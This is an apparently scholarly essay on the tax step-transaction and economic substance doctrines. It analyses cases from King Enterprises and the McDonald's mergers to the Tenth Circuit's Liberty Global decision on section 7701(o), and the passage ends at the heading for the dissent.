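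If the share purchase was a separate transaction, King owed tax on its whole gain from selling its Tenco shares. If the purchase and the merger were one transaction, they were a reorganization. King then owed no tax yet on the Minute Maid shares, and the cash and notes counted as a dividend, 85 percent of which a corporate shareholder could deduct. King used this treatment on its return, which left only about $78,000 taxable.

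The government pointed out that nothing had obliged Minute Maid to carry out the merger, and cited Gordon. The U.S. Court of Claims replied that Gordon concerned a different kind of reorganization, and that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it applied only to steps the parties were bound to take. It then treated the purchase and the merger as one transaction. No witness had testified that Tenco's shareholders knew of the merger plan when they sold. But the merger followed so soon after the sale that the court did not believe Minute Maid had only thought of it afterwards. The court inferred that the plan must have been "something more than inchoate, if something less than announced".

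This inference was reasonable for Minute Maid but is harder to justify for King, whose tax now depended on a decision that another company made after the sale. Jeffrey Kwall and Kristina Maynard, whose criticism Grossberg reports, argue that a later act by one party should not change the tax of another who neither knew nor should have known of it. The government also lost revenue from both companies, because Minute Maid had obtained a ruling that let it treat the deal as a purchase and claim a higher basis in Tenco's assets, while King treated the same deal as a reorganization and postponed tax on its shares.

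Later courts have had better evidence of what the parties intended. In *Heinz* (2007), one of Silverman's examples, a subsidiary of the food company H.J. Heinz bought 3.5 million Heinz shares on the market for $130 million. It transferred all but 175,000 of them to its parent in exchange for a note, sold the rest to an outside investor for about $7 million, and claimed a loss of $124 million. The claim relied on a rule that would have added the transferred shares' tax basis to that of the remaining shares. But the subsidiary had hired Goldman Sachs to design the note before it was authorized to buy any shares. The court ignored the subsidiary's ownership and treated Heinz as having bought its shares directly from the public.

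Even a real business purpose does not necessarily defeat this test. In *True v. United States* (1999), an oil company owned by the True family bought ranch land and exchanged it for oil and gas leases owned by a family partnership. Family members then received the land and transferred it to another partnership, which ran the ranches. This route allowed the oil company to claim deductions on leases whose cost the family had already fully deducted. The Trues said that the oil company had bought the land because it had more cash available. The Tenth Circuit held that a business purpose does not by itself prevent a court from joining steps, as Grossberg explains. The family admitted that it had intended from the start to put the land in the ranching partnership. It did not need to write this plan into contracts because no outsider could have interfered.

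The test has no clear outer limit. Joshua Rosenberg, another critic whom Grossberg discusses, points out that it might join any two exchanges if the taxpayer already had the second in mind when making the first. That would cover many ordinary business plans. Hobbet adds that a court must decide which steps belong to a series before it can describe the end result, so the result is a poor reason for joining them. Hobbet's objection applies less to a version of the test that looks for evidence of a plan. In *Merrill Lynch* (2003), for example, the Tax Court asked whether there was a "firm and fixed plan" or only a "vague anticipation". It found that there was a plan, based on slides and a written summary that executives presented to the directors four days after the first step.

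### Two groups of restaurant owners

In the 1970s McDonald's bought back restaurants from two groups of franchise owners through mergers, paying both groups in its own shares. Both groups sold nearly all the shares within months. One court treated the merger and the later sale of shares as a single transaction, while another treated them as separate.

Both cases depended on the rule from Cortland Specialty and Pinellas Ice that the old owners must keep a lasting stake in the business. If they exchange their companies for shares and then sell the shares under the same plan, a court may decide that they really sold their companies for cash.

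The first group, led by Garb and Stern, began negotiating with McDonald's in 1968. The group wanted cash, but McDonald's insisted on paying in shares so that it could use a favorable accounting method called pooling of interests, and the talks broke down. The U.S. Tax Court's *McDonald's of Zion, 432, Ill., Inc. v. Commissioner* (1981) records that the group accepted 361,235 shares in 1973. The shares were unregistered, so the group could not yet sell them freely to the public. But McDonald's agreed to include them in a registration planned for June, and gave the group a right to force one later if necessary. The merger took effect on April 1. McDonald's postponed the June registration when its share price fell from $60 to $52, and completed another on October 3. The group then sold almost all its shares for more than $71 each.

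McDonald's wanted the merger and the sale treated as one transaction, because a taxable purchase would give its new subsidiaries a higher basis in the restaurants' assets. The Commissioner wanted the steps treated separately, and the U.S. Tax Court agreed. It found that the group had always intended to sell, but it would not combine the steps because the merger did not oblige the group to sell.

The Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982) reversed the Tax Court and held that the steps met all three tests. The group's long insistence on cash met the end result test because it showed what everyone had intended. On interdependence, the judges asked whether the merger would have happened without guarantees that the shares could be sold, and answered "certainly no". The binding commitment test was harder to meet, since nobody had promised to sell. The judges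 said that the facts satisfied its spirit, if not its letter, because the right to force a registration made a prompt sale very likely.

The second group was the Penrod family, which ran 16 McDonald's restaurants in South Florida. Jack Penrod owned most of the business with his brothers Bob and Chuck and their brother-in-law Ron Peeples. In February 1975 the president of McDonald's told Jack he wanted to buy the restaurants. The family received 106,464 unregistered McDonald's shares on May 15 and could demand their registration from mid-August. In January 1976 they sold about 90 percent of them.

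This time the Commissioner wanted the steps treated as one, and argued that the Penrods had cashed out in 1975. That would have moved their gain into an earlier year. Much of it would also have become short-term, because three of the four had acquired most of their stakes only in January 1975. Some evidence supported him, because Jack had been planning a rival chain, Wuv's, since 1974 and incorporated it the day after the merger.

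Judge Simpson nevertheless found that the family had meant to keep the shares. Jack had never asked for cash, and his lawyer had negotiated the registration rights out of habit, without the family asking. When the rights took effect in August, nobody used them. In October Jack arranged a loan of up to $2 million for Wuv's, and his controller told the bank that Jack would sell some McDonald's shares but keep about $2 million worth as collateral. The other three had stayed on at McDonald's hoping for franchises, until relations broke down and the company dismissed Bob. The family first asked to sell in November, when the price had risen from about $44 to $58.

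The important difference between the two cases was in the negotiations. The Garb-Stern group had spent years refusing shares and took them only when it could be sure of selling them. The Penrods accepted shares without complaint, and their reasons for selling arose later. Timing and registration rights do not explain the different outcomes, since the Garb-Stern group sold after about six months and the Penrods after about eight, and both groups had rights to demand registration.

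The rise in the share price is weaker evidence, because the Garb-Stern group also sold at a good price. The U.S. Tax Court could easily have interpreted Jack's plans for Wuv's the other way. It ruled as it did because it believed his testimony, which his dealings with the bank supported. Another judge might have given more weight to Jack's founding a competitor of McDonald's one day after he became a large McDonald's shareholder.

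### How much time has to pass

Grossberg notes that courts have joined events five years apart and refused to join others that took place within 30 minutes. *Heintz v. Commissioner* (1955) contains a similar contrast. The owners of a wartime manufacturer sold it on March 5, 1946, for cash and preferred shares in the buyer, and the buyer merged with the company the next day. The Tax Court treated the sale and the merger as separate but, according to the account in *Penrod*, linked the sale to a resale of the preferred shares five months later. The owners had wanted only cash, and had taken the shares because the buyer's representatives promised that the shares would be sold in a public offering within 30 days.

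The time between two steps is evidence of whether they were planned together. A short gap, as in King Enterprises, makes it hard to believe that the second step was an afterthought. During a long gap, prices move and people quarrel, which may create a new reason for the second step. Other evidence can outweigh either inference. In *Arrowsmith* (1952), the former owner of a dissolved corporation paid a judgment against it four years after the liquidation. Hobbet describes how the Supreme Court treated the payment as part of the liquidation because it was a cost of the same transaction.

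Under the three tests, a court considers the time between steps along with the other facts. If courts instead adopted a fixed period, people with a plan would wait until it ended, and people who happened to act twice within it would be taxed as if the two steps were connected. Some tax statutes and regulations do set time windows, often as presumptions that a taxpayer can rebut.

### One bakery and three answers

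An invented example shows how the tests can disagree. Ruth owns a bakery with a basis of $100,000 and a value of $1,000,000.

1. On January 10, 2025, she transfers it to a new company in exchange for all 1,000 of its shares.
2. On February 10 she sells 150 shares to Tom, an unrelated investor, for $150,000.
3. On September 10 she sells him another 250 for $250,000.

Section 351, the modern version of the rule in American Bantam Car, exempts the January transfer from tax if Ruth has control of the company, meaning at least 80 percent, immediately afterwards. If the three steps are separate, she had 100 percent on January 10 and owes no tax on the transfer. She pays tax only on her gain from the shares she sold, which is $400,000 less a basis of $40,000, or $360,000. The gain in her other shares remains untaxed until she sells them.

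If all three steps are one transaction, Ruth ended it with 60 percent and the exemption fails. Her whole gain of $900,000 on the bakery becomes taxable, though she then has no further gain on the shares. Including only the February sale would change nothing, because she still held 85 percent after it. The result depends on whether the September sale is part of the same transaction, which depends on what Ruth had planned or promised by January 10.

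| Ruth's position on January 10 | Binding commitment | Interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had no plan to sell; Tom approached her later | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| She planned to sell Tom 40 percent, but wanted the company anyway | Separate | Separate | Joined |
| She planned the sale and would not have formed the company without it | Separate | Joined | Joined |
| The same, and she had signed a contract to sell Tom 400 shares | Joined | Joined | Joined |

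The second row describes many honest business owners. Ruth wants a company to protect her from the bakery's debts, and hopes to bring in an investor during the year. A court that followed American Bantam Car would tax her on $360,000, but one that applied the end result test could tax her on $900,000 if it found, for example, an email to her banker setting out the plan. The situation in the third row is also common. Under the binding commitment test, she keeps the exemption there only because she and Tom waited to sign.

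### Whether courts need different tests

Courts have no rule for choosing which test to use, which was one of Rosenberg's main complaints. Silverman cites True for the view that a transaction has to meet only one test for the doctrine to apply. On that view, the broadest test usually decides the case when the IRS challenges a transaction.

Judges disagree about which test is the broadest. In *Penrod*, the U.S. Tax Court said it was the end result test and called interdependence a variation of it. In *Superior Trading* (2011), according to Grossberg, the same court ranked interdependence as the most permissive. In the *McDonald's* case, the Seventh Circuit applied a version of the binding commitment test that required no commitment, only a likely sale.

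This disorder can be partly defended. Different provisions of the tax code describe different kinds of events, and Hobbet argues that courts adjust the doctrine to fit them. A reorganization normally involves many acts, so a loose connection may be enough to join them. A "distribution" sounds like a single event, so the Supreme Court in Gordon required a firm commitment before it would treat two distributions as one. This explains why Gordon and King Enterprises had different outcomes, but not the McDonald's litigation, in which two courts applied the same provision to the same facts, agreed that the owners had intended to sell, and still reached opposite results.

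Some critics want fewer tests. Stephen Bowen proposed abolishing the end result test and treating interdependent steps as one only where a contract or economic pressure, such as a threatened foreclosure, compels the later step. Grossberg offers the Garb-Stern group as a counterexample, because nothing compelled them to sell, yet the merger made no sense to them unless they could.

He proposes replacing all three tests with two, depending on who the parties are. For unrelated parties, a court would ask whether a reasonable outsider would understand their words and actions to show a mutual intention to combine the steps. He takes this from contract law, which holds people to what they appear to agree to, whatever they privately think. The test would not require a binding promise. One contract that assumed the other had already taken effect might be enough, and so might a history of doing the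 same two things in sequence.

For related parties, such as companies with the same owner, a court would ask whether each step was economically justified on its own. It would compare the steps with what unrelated businesses in a similar position would do. If such businesses would never have taken an intermediate step, the owner would have to show that the step had real economic effects, especially on outsiders, or that the companies had carried on business for a significant time before the last step. Grossberg treats related parties differently because they can rely on unwritten understandings and can create companies and payments on paper at little cost.

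The proposal would change the results of some well-known cases. King Enterprises would lose because it and Minute Maid had expressed no shared intention to merge. The owners in Heintz would lose because their documents all assumed that a merger would follow the sale. McDonald's would also lose, but only because Grossberg adds a further rule. The IRS could join steps by showing a mutual intention, but McDonald's would have to show a contractual obligation to sell the shares. It is not clear how strict this rule would be, because elsewhere in the article he would let taxpayers rely on a later step that their contract merely anticipates.

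The new tests are also less objective than their names suggest. Grossberg criticizes the interdependence test for making judges guess how a reasonable business would behave, yet his own tests require the same guess for every transaction between related parties. He also makes an exception for deals in which one side does not care about tax, such as a pension fund that pays none. In those deals, a court would use the stricter test for related parties if the government proved, among other things, that the main purpose was to avoid tax, so courts would again have to consider motive.

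The distinction between related and unrelated parties is the stronger part of the proposal. Ruth would no longer lose the exemption because of her private email to her banker, since Tom had not shared in the plan. The True family would still lose, because an unrelated oil company would have had little reason to buy ranches and exchange them for exhausted leases. A court could conclude this without relying on the family's admission of its intent.

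## What replaces the collapsed steps, and where courts refuse to collapse them

After a court joins several steps, it must decide what the combined transaction legally is, which lawyers call recharacterization. This was easy for Ruth's bakery, because section 351 depends only on the percentage she held at the end. In most cases the joined steps could count as more than one kind of transaction, each taxed differently.

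Sometimes a court accepts every step as it happened and changes only the moment at which it applies a rule. In Merrill Lynch, as Silverman explains, a leasing subsidiary sold its shares in another company, Merlease, to a sister subsidiary. The group then sold the leasing subsidiary to an outsider. On the day of the first sale, the leasing subsidiary still counted as an owner of Merlease through other companies in the group, so the tax code would have treated the price it received as a dividend. That dividend would have raised the group's basis in the leasing subsidiary and let the group claim a loss when it sold the subsidiary. The Tax Court instead tested ownership after the second sale, when the leasing subsidiary had no remaining tie to Merlease. It therefore treated the price as an ordinary sale price, so the basis did not rise and the group could not claim the loss.

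A court goes further when it decides that somebody other than the named seller made a sale.

### Who sold the property

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945) concerned a company formed in 1934 only to own an apartment building in Florida. Minnie Miller and her husband owned all its shares. In October 1939 the company began negotiating to sell the building to its tenants and their relatives, and the parties agreed on terms orally. On February 22, 1940, they met to put the agreement in writing, but the company's lawyer told the buyers that the sale could not go ahead because the company would owe a large income tax.

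The next day the company declared a "liquidating dividend" and deeded the building to the Millers. They signed a contract to sell it to the tenants' sister on nearly the same terms, and credited her with the $1,000 that the tenants had paid the company about six weeks earlier. She received the building three days later. At the time, companies owed no tax when they distributed property that had risen in value, so if the Millers were the sellers, nobody owed corporate tax on the gain.

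The Tax Court found that the company had never abandoned its sale. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this finding and taxed the company as the seller. Justice Hugo Black wrote that every step from the first negotiations onward was relevant, and that a seller cannot turn its own sale into another person's by using that person as "a conduit through which to pass title". The company argued that its oral agreement was unenforceable under Florida law, but Black thought this unimportant because the sale had in fact gone through.

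Five years later Black wrote the opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cumberland Pub. Svc. Co.* (1950), and this time the taxpayer won. The company generated electricity with diesel engines in three Kentucky counties and could not compete with a cooperative that distributed cheaper power from the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its shareholders offered to sell the cooperative their shares. The cooperative refused but offered to buy the company's transmission and distribution equipment, which the company declined because of the tax it would owe. The shareholders then proposed to take the equipment out of the company and sell it themselves, and the cooperative agreed. The company gave the shareholders the equipment, sold its other assets and dissolved, and the shareholders completed the sale.

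The Commissioner collected $17,000 from the company on the theory that its shareholders had been a conduit for a sale by the company. The company sued for a refund and won in the Court of Claims, which found that it had never planned to make the sale and that its liquidation was genuine. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed, although the shareholders admitted that they had chosen this method to save tax. Black pointed out that they could have reached the same result in three ways. The company would have owed tax if it had sold the equipment itself, but not if the shareholders had sold their shares or, as they did, received the equipment and then sold it. He conceded that the distinction could be "particularly shadowy and artificial" in a company with few owners, but said that Congress had made it and the Court had to accept it.

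In both cases the owners ended up with the money and the buyer with the property, but the companies had acted differently beforehand. The Millers' company had negotiated the sale, agreed on terms and taken a payment, and it never dissolved. The Kentucky company had refused to sell. The difference is real but slight, because in a small company the same few people negotiate, whether as directors or as shareholders. The Kentucky owners did better mainly because they thought about the tax before their company had agreed to anything.

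Black also treated who the seller was as a question of fact and deferred to the trial court both times, so either case might have come out differently before another trial judge. One judge of the Court of Claims had dissented, believing that *Court Holding* required the opposite result.

The Fifth Circuit's *Hines v. United States* (1973) suggests that dissolution is the less important of these facts. A company in financial difficulty considered selling its timberland, but decided not to negotiate with buyers because of the double tax. Instead, it stayed in business and distributed the land to its shareholders, who sold it. The district court taxed the company on the gain because the main purpose of the distribution had been to avoid tax. The Fifth Circuit reversed because the company had taken no part in the sale.

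Congress made most of these disputes pointless in 1986. As Blank and Staudt note in *Corporate Shams* (2012), a company must now recognize the gain when it distributes property that has risen in value. The company owes tax whether it sells a building itself or gives the building to its owners to sell, so courts seldom need to decide who the seller was.

### A merger in one ruling, a liquidation in another

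The IRS also has to recharacterize transactions in revenue rulings, which explain how it will apply the law to a stated set of facts. Two of these rulings begin with the same common method of buying a company. The acquirer creates a temporary subsidiary, which merges into the target. The target survives as the acquirer's wholly owned subsidiary, and its former shareholders receive acquirer shares and some cash. In effect, the acquirer has bought the target's shares. Under the same plan, the acquirer then absorbs the target.

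In the first situation in the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2001-46* (2001), an acquirer used a temporary subsidiary to buy a target, paying the target's shareholders 70 percent in shares and 30 percent in cash. The target then merged into the acquirer. The first step would have been taxable on its own, because that kind of reorganization requires the acquirer to pay for at least 80 percent of the target with its own voting shares. The IRS ignored the subsidiary and treated both steps as one direct merger, which doesn't have that requirement and qualified as a reorganization.

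In Revenue Ruling 2008-25, a company acquired a target with assets worth 150 and debts of 50 (the IRS gave no units). The target's one shareholder received voting shares worth 90 and cash of 10. This first step would have qualified as a reorganization if the target had survived, but the target then liquidated into the acquirer. The IRS therefore had to consider the two steps together, and could not fit them into any type of reorganization. They were not a merger, because a liquidation is a different procedure under state law. Another type covers purchases of a company's assets, but the acquirer must pay for at least 80 percent of the assets with voting shares. Here the acquirer paid for only 60 percent with shares, and covered the rest with cash and by taking over the target's debts.

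That left a taxable purchase of the target's assets, but the IRS would not treat the deal that way. Bloomberg Law's *Did IRS Misuse ‘Step’ Doctrine in Revenue Ruling 2008-25?* explains that an asset purchase would have given the acquirer a basis equal to its cost. Section 338 of the tax code lets a buyer of shares choose that treatment by making a formal election, which also triggers tax on the gain in the target's assets. Congress had intended section 338 to replace the older, judge-made Kimbell-Diamond rule, which could turn a share purchase into an asset purchase without an election. The IRS therefore kept the steps separate, as a taxable purchase of shares followed by a tax-free liquidation.

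| | Rev. Rul. 2001-46, first situation | Rev. Rul. 2008-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the target's shareholders | 70% shares, 30% cash | 90% shares, 10% cash |
| Second step | Target merges into acquirer | Target liquidates into acquirer |
| IRS treatment | One merger | Share purchase, then liquidation |
| Tax on the former shareholders | Postponed on the shares they received | Due at once on the whole gain |
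| Acquirer's basis in the assets | The target's old basis | The target's old basis |

The shareholder who took less cash was therefore the one taxed on everything at once. The Tax Adviser's *Characterizing multistep transactions* (2020) attributes this entirely to the choice between a merger and a liquidation, since the parties' economic and legal positions were otherwise the same before and after. It concludes that form matters even in transactions the IRS is willing to collapse. The IRS can answer that Congress defined each type of reorganization partly by its form.

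The order of the IRS's reasoning in the 2008 ruling is more unusual. The three tests suggest that a court first decides whether steps belong together and then works out what they amount to. The IRS instead began with what the combined steps would amount to, found that Congress had ruled out that result, and separated them again. It found no such conflict in 2001, because a single tax-free merger left the acquirer with the target's old basis.

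### Steps that never happened

A court may ignore a step or combine it with another, but it generally may not add one. *Revisiting the Step Transaction Doctrine* (Wood and Daher, 2004) summarizes the leading case, *Esmark* (1988). Esmark wanted to dispose of its energy business, Vickers, and Mobil Oil wanted to buy it. At Esmark's invitation, Mobil offered to buy Esmark shares from the public. Mobil then traded the shares it had bought to Esmark for nearly all the shares in Vickers. Tax law at the time could exempt such an exchange, while a sale of Vickers for cash would have been taxable.

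The Commissioner wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold Vickers to Mobil for cash and used the money to buy back its own shares. But Mobil paid the cash directly to Esmark's public shareholders, and Esmark never received it or made those shareholders an offer. The Tax Court refused to invent the missing steps. It also found no more direct route to the result the parties wanted. The Commissioner's version had as many steps as the real one, so Esmark could choose the version with the lower tax. The Sixth Circuit later defended a similar freedom of choice in *Summa Holdings* (2017).

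The Second Circuit had reached a similar conclusion in *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973). Philip Grove, who owned most of a construction company, gave some of its shares to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and kept the right to the income from the gift for life. The company later bought the shares back from the institute. The Commissioner argued that the company had really bought the shares from Grove and he had donated the cash, which would have meant he owed tax on a dividend. The court disagreed because the institute had owned the shares and was not obliged to sell them, and Grove had never received the price.

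*Court Holding* fits this rule even though the Millers' company never signed a contract or conveyed the building to the buyer. The company had negotiated the deal and accepted $1,000, so the Court could attribute the sale to it by disregarding only the Millers' brief ownership. In *Heinz*, too, the remaining steps made sense without the subsidiary, because Heinz ended up with shares that had come from the public. But disregarding Mobil's brief ownership of Esmark shares would have left an exchange of the public's Esmark shares for Vickers shares, which never took place.

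In *Esmark*, the Tax Court also relied on the lasting effects of each step. Mobil held its Esmark shares only briefly, but the shareholders who sold to it had permanently given up their investment, and Esmark had permanently given up Vickers. The Averill Corporation, by contrast, existed for six days and affected no one except Gregory. This distinction is useful, but it depends on which party a court looks at. A critic of *Esmark* can fairly say that the share purchase was, for Mobil, only a way to pay for Vickers. Wood and Daher note that other courts criticized the decision, and that the Seventh Circuit was less favorable to taxpayers in *Schneider Estate* (1988), a year before it affirmed *Esmark*.

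### Who may ask for a collapse

Only the taxpayer and the government can raise the doctrine in a tax case, and courts give the government more freedom to use it. The IRS can use it to deny a company the reorganization it planned, or to impose one it tried to avoid. A taxpayer is generally bound by the form it chose (The Tax Adviser cites the Supreme Court's *National Alfalfa*, 1974).

The strictest version is from the Third Circuit's decision in *Danielson* (1967). The owners of a loan company sold their shares under a contract that assigned part of the price to their promise not to compete with the buyer. Payments for such a promise were taxed as ordinary income, so the sellers later argued that the whole price was for the shares. The court held that a party could challenge the tax effect of its own agreement only with evidence that would let it change the agreement in a dispute with the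 other party, such as proof of fraud or duress. Some other courts instead require "strong proof", which is somewhat easier to provide.

This imbalance is reasonable because the taxpayer chose the documents, with advice, and the IRS saw them only afterwards. If taxpayers could disown their documents, they could wait to see which version of the deal was taxed less. The Treasury could also lose revenue on both sides of a deal. In *Danielson*, the buyer could deduct what it had paid for the promise, and the sellers wanted to treat the same money as a capital gain.

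King Enterprises and McDonald's nevertheless persuaded courts to join the steps in their cases. Both companies accepted that the purchases, mergers and sales had taken place as their contracts described, and argued only about the combined effect. This is easier for a court to allow than the request in *Danielson*, where the sellers wanted the court to ignore the price allocation they had signed.

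### How consistent the Supreme Court has been

Most scholars of these cases consider the results unpredictable. Blank and Staudt illustrate the problem by comparing *Court Holding* with *Cottage Savings* (1991). In *Cottage Savings*, a savings association exchanged mortgages that had lost value for nearly identical ones and claimed a tax loss of $2.4 million. The Supreme Court allowed the loss, although the exchange left the association in the same economic position.

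They looked for a pattern in all 919 federal tax cases they could find that the Supreme Court decided between 1909 and 2011. Of these, 364 concerned corporate tax. In 137 of those, the government's brief alleged some kind of abuse, and 50 of those briefs pointed to multiple steps. The government won 89 of the 137 cases, or 65 percent, though the article also gives the figure as 61 percent. It won less often when it alleged abuse than in other tax cases, by 18 percentage points after the Second World War, but the difference over the whole period was not statistically significant.

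Blank and Staudt then estimated how particular features of a case affected the government's chances. Its chances rose by 15 to 22 points if it pointed to accounting irregularities, such as a company reporting more income in its financial accounts than on its tax return, and by 22 to 28 points if the company had claimed a refund on its return. But an allegation that the company had no business purpose made no significant difference. Blank and Staudt suggest that companies may usually have an equally persuasive answer, and urge policymakers to consider more objective rules.

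The results for multistep transactions are harder to interpret. An allegation of multiple steps alone lowered the government's chances of winning by 35 points, and an allegation of third-party involvement alone lowered them by 36. Blank and Staudt report that the two together raised its chances by 50 points, and they advise government lawyers to combine them. But that 50-point gain must be added to the two separate losses, which total 71 points. The government won 60 percent of the cases with both features, slightly less than its overall rate, so the advice seems poorly supported.

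Their model gave the government a 62 percent chance of winning *Court Holding* and a 28 percent chance in *Cumberland*, and the government won the first and lost the second. This match is weaker evidence of legal consistency than it seems, because the model also includes national defense spending, which was far higher in 1945 than in 1950. The published figures imply that the model predicted the winner in about 77 percent of all 137 cases, compared with 65 percent for always predicting a government win. The model's advantage would probably shrink on new cases, since Blank and Staudt tested it on the same decisions they had used to build it.

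The study is still good evidence that the outcomes are not random, but it is weaker evidence of how courts apply the step-transaction doctrine today. The Supreme Court decided 93 of the 137 cases before 1950, most disputes end in lower courts, and parties may settle the clearest ones. If the government rarely appealed when a company had a strong business purpose, for example, the study would understate how much purpose matters.

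### The baseline a borrowed rule would need

A court can recharacterize a transaction for tax purposes because tax law already specifies how to treat the simpler transaction that replaces it, such as a sale by a company or a dividend. A rule for other kinds of duty would have to specify that treatment itself.

Suppose an AI developer spins off the unit that runs its most capable model. The unit transfers the model to a new company, which later merges back into the developer. A court that collapsed these steps could find that the developer kept the model and owed its safety duties throughout. It could instead find that the developer transferred the model to a successor, which owed the duties until the re-merger. If a serious incident went unreported before the re-merger, the developer would be liable on the first view and the new company on the second. A statute that only required courts to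 disregard the restructuring would not settle which company was liable.

The baseline also has to cover an outright sale of the model. If the developer could lawfully end its duties that way, a court that followed *Cumberland* or *Esmark* might let it choose another genuine route to the same result. The statute would also need to specify what the responsible company must do about the period that has already passed. Unlike an old tax bill, which a company can pay with interest, a warning about an incident two years ago can no longer be timely.

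## Statutes that write the doctrines down

When the doctrines existed only in court decisions, taxpayers had to predict which steps a court would join and what tax would follow. Legislatures have since settled some of this by statute. Congress enacted a broad standard, section 7701(o) of the tax code, and a narrow rule with a time window, section 355(e). Canada's Parliament enacted a general anti-avoidance rule, which can deny any income tax benefit that a taxpayer gets by following the letter of the law while defeating its purpose.

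### The economic substance doctrine in section 7701(o)

By 2010, American courts of appeals mostly judged a suspicious transaction by whether it had real economic effects apart from tax and whether the taxpayer had a purpose other than saving tax. According to the US Tax Court's opinion in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), some courts required a transaction to pass both tests, others accepted either, and a third group weighed a range of factors. In *Coltec* (2004), the Court of Federal Claims questioned whether judges could use the economic substance doctrine against someone who had complied with the tax code, since this might intrude on Congress's powers. An appeals court vacated that decision, but it was one of the reasons Congress decided to legislate, according to Wells's *Economic Substance Doctrine* (2010), which the Tenth Circuit later quoted.

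Section 7701(o) requires a transaction to pass both tests. Leaving federal income tax aside, the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", and the taxpayer must have "a substantial purpose" for entering into it. A taxpayer who relies on the prospect of profit must show that the expected pre-tax profit is substantial compared with the tax saving. Diggs, whose $3,463 was due in thirty-six years, would have been very unlikely to show that.

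The two tests apply only to a transaction to which the doctrine is "relevant". A limit like this is necessary because Congress often rewards people for doing things that make no sense without the tax benefit. A company that buys tax credits for clean energy, for example, might fail both tests while doing what Congress wanted. A House committee report also listed basic business choices to which the doctrine would ordinarily not apply, such as whether to finance a company with debt or with shares. But the statute does not define "relevant". It requires courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if Congress had never enacted the section, but no court before 2010 had used the word in this way.

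The penalties make the question of relevance more important. A taxpayer who underpays can normally avoid a penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, often by proving that she relied on a competent adviser. Congress did not allow this defense for transactions without economic substance. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) describes a strict-liability penalty of 20 percent, which rises to 40 percent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. On an underpayment of $1 million, disclosure saves $200,000. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) notes that the taxpayer has to disclose when she files her return, so she must decide whether to draw attention to the transaction before she knows if anyone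 will examine it.

### Project Soy

The leading appeals court decision on section 7701(o) is the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, issued on April 21, 2026. Liberty Global, Inc. was an American company in an international telecommunications group with a British parent. Through a foreign subsidiary, it owned 56.6 percent of a Belgian holding company, which owned the operating company Telenet Group. In 2018 Liberty Global planned to sell this stake to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion.

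Tax law treats the gain on such a sale as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's accumulated earnings. Section 245A, enacted in 2017, lets an American corporation deduct such dividends. The same law also taxed American owners every year on most of the earnings of foreign companies they controlled. The district court found that Congress meant the deduction only for earnings exempt from that annual tax. But the annual tax applied only to a shareholder who still owned the foreign company on the last day of its tax year. If the company made a large profit and its American owner sold it shortly before year-end, the profit escaped the annual tax but could still count toward the deductible dividend.

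Liberty Global's advisers called this gap a "last day of year rule/mismatch". To use it, they needed the Belgian holding company to have large earnings in 2018. The first three steps of their plan, codenamed Project Soy, created $4.8 billion in earnings.

1. On December 26, Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion under Belgian company law. This gave the holding company a claim for money against it.
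2. The holding company bought a finance company from Telenet Group for $4. The finance company had made loans to Telenet Group, and for tax purposes these now belonged to the holding company.
3. Telenet Group replaced some of its common shares with debt and debt-like preferred shares, and changed its legal form. Until then, American tax law had treated it as a division of the holding company, and a company cannot owe money to itself. The new form made it a separate corporation, so the debts began to count. Tax law treated the holding company as having exchanged the whole business for shares and debt, at a gain of $4.6 billion.
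4. Liberty Global's foreign subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note.

The group completed all four steps in four days. Liberty Global knew that the Treasury might close the gap with a retroactive regulation, and in 2019 the Treasury issued one. The company complied at first, reporting almost $2 billion of the new earnings as taxable and claiming a deduction of about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return that deducted the full $2.4 billion, and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The district court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had not given the public a chance to comment. But in 2023 the same court denied the deduction under section 7701(o).

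This sequence is a fair argument for a general standard, because the specific fix came only after the transaction and then failed for a procedural reason, while section 7701(o) had been in force since 2010.

Liberty Global conceded that none of the first three steps had meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose, and that it probably would not have taken them without the fourth. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because the company had followed the tax code exactly and had used ordinary transactions such as forming a corporation and choosing its legal form.

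### The plan as a whole

The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. Judge Murphy wrote for the majority that courts since *Gregory* had disregarded transactions that complied with the literal terms of the code, and that Congress had defined the codified doctrine as the common law one. He held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer tries "to mechanically utilize" the code's provisions to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. Liberty Global never argued on appeal that Congress had intended the benefit it claimed.

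Section 7701(o) defines a transaction to include "a series of transactions", and Murphy treated Project Soy as one transaction because its steps were closely integrated, took four days and had a single aim. A basic business transaction among those steps could not exempt the rest. Otherwise, he reasoned, tax advisers would protect any scheme by adding one. He did not decide whether a basic business transaction is exempt when it stands alone.

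The outcome of a case like this can depend on how the court draws the boundaries of the transaction. Viewed separately, the steps of Project Soy are a capital reduction, a small purchase, a change of legal form and a sale. The code permits all of these, so the company keeps its deduction. If a court disregards the first three steps but keeps the sale, as the district court did, the earnings disappear and the $2.4 billion gain is taxable. If it disregards all four, there is no sale and so no gain to tax.

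Liberty Global argued on appeal that the doctrine must apply to every step or to none, but the Tenth Circuit refused to consider the argument because the company had not raised it in the district court. The majority therefore looked at the whole plan when deciding that the doctrine was relevant but affirmed a judgment that removed only part of it. The simplest justification for this difference is that Liberty Global's concessions covered only the first three steps. A company that conceded less could force a court to explain which steps it was removing and why. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) accordingly stresses the need to define a transaction's scope carefully.

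### Judge Eid's dissent

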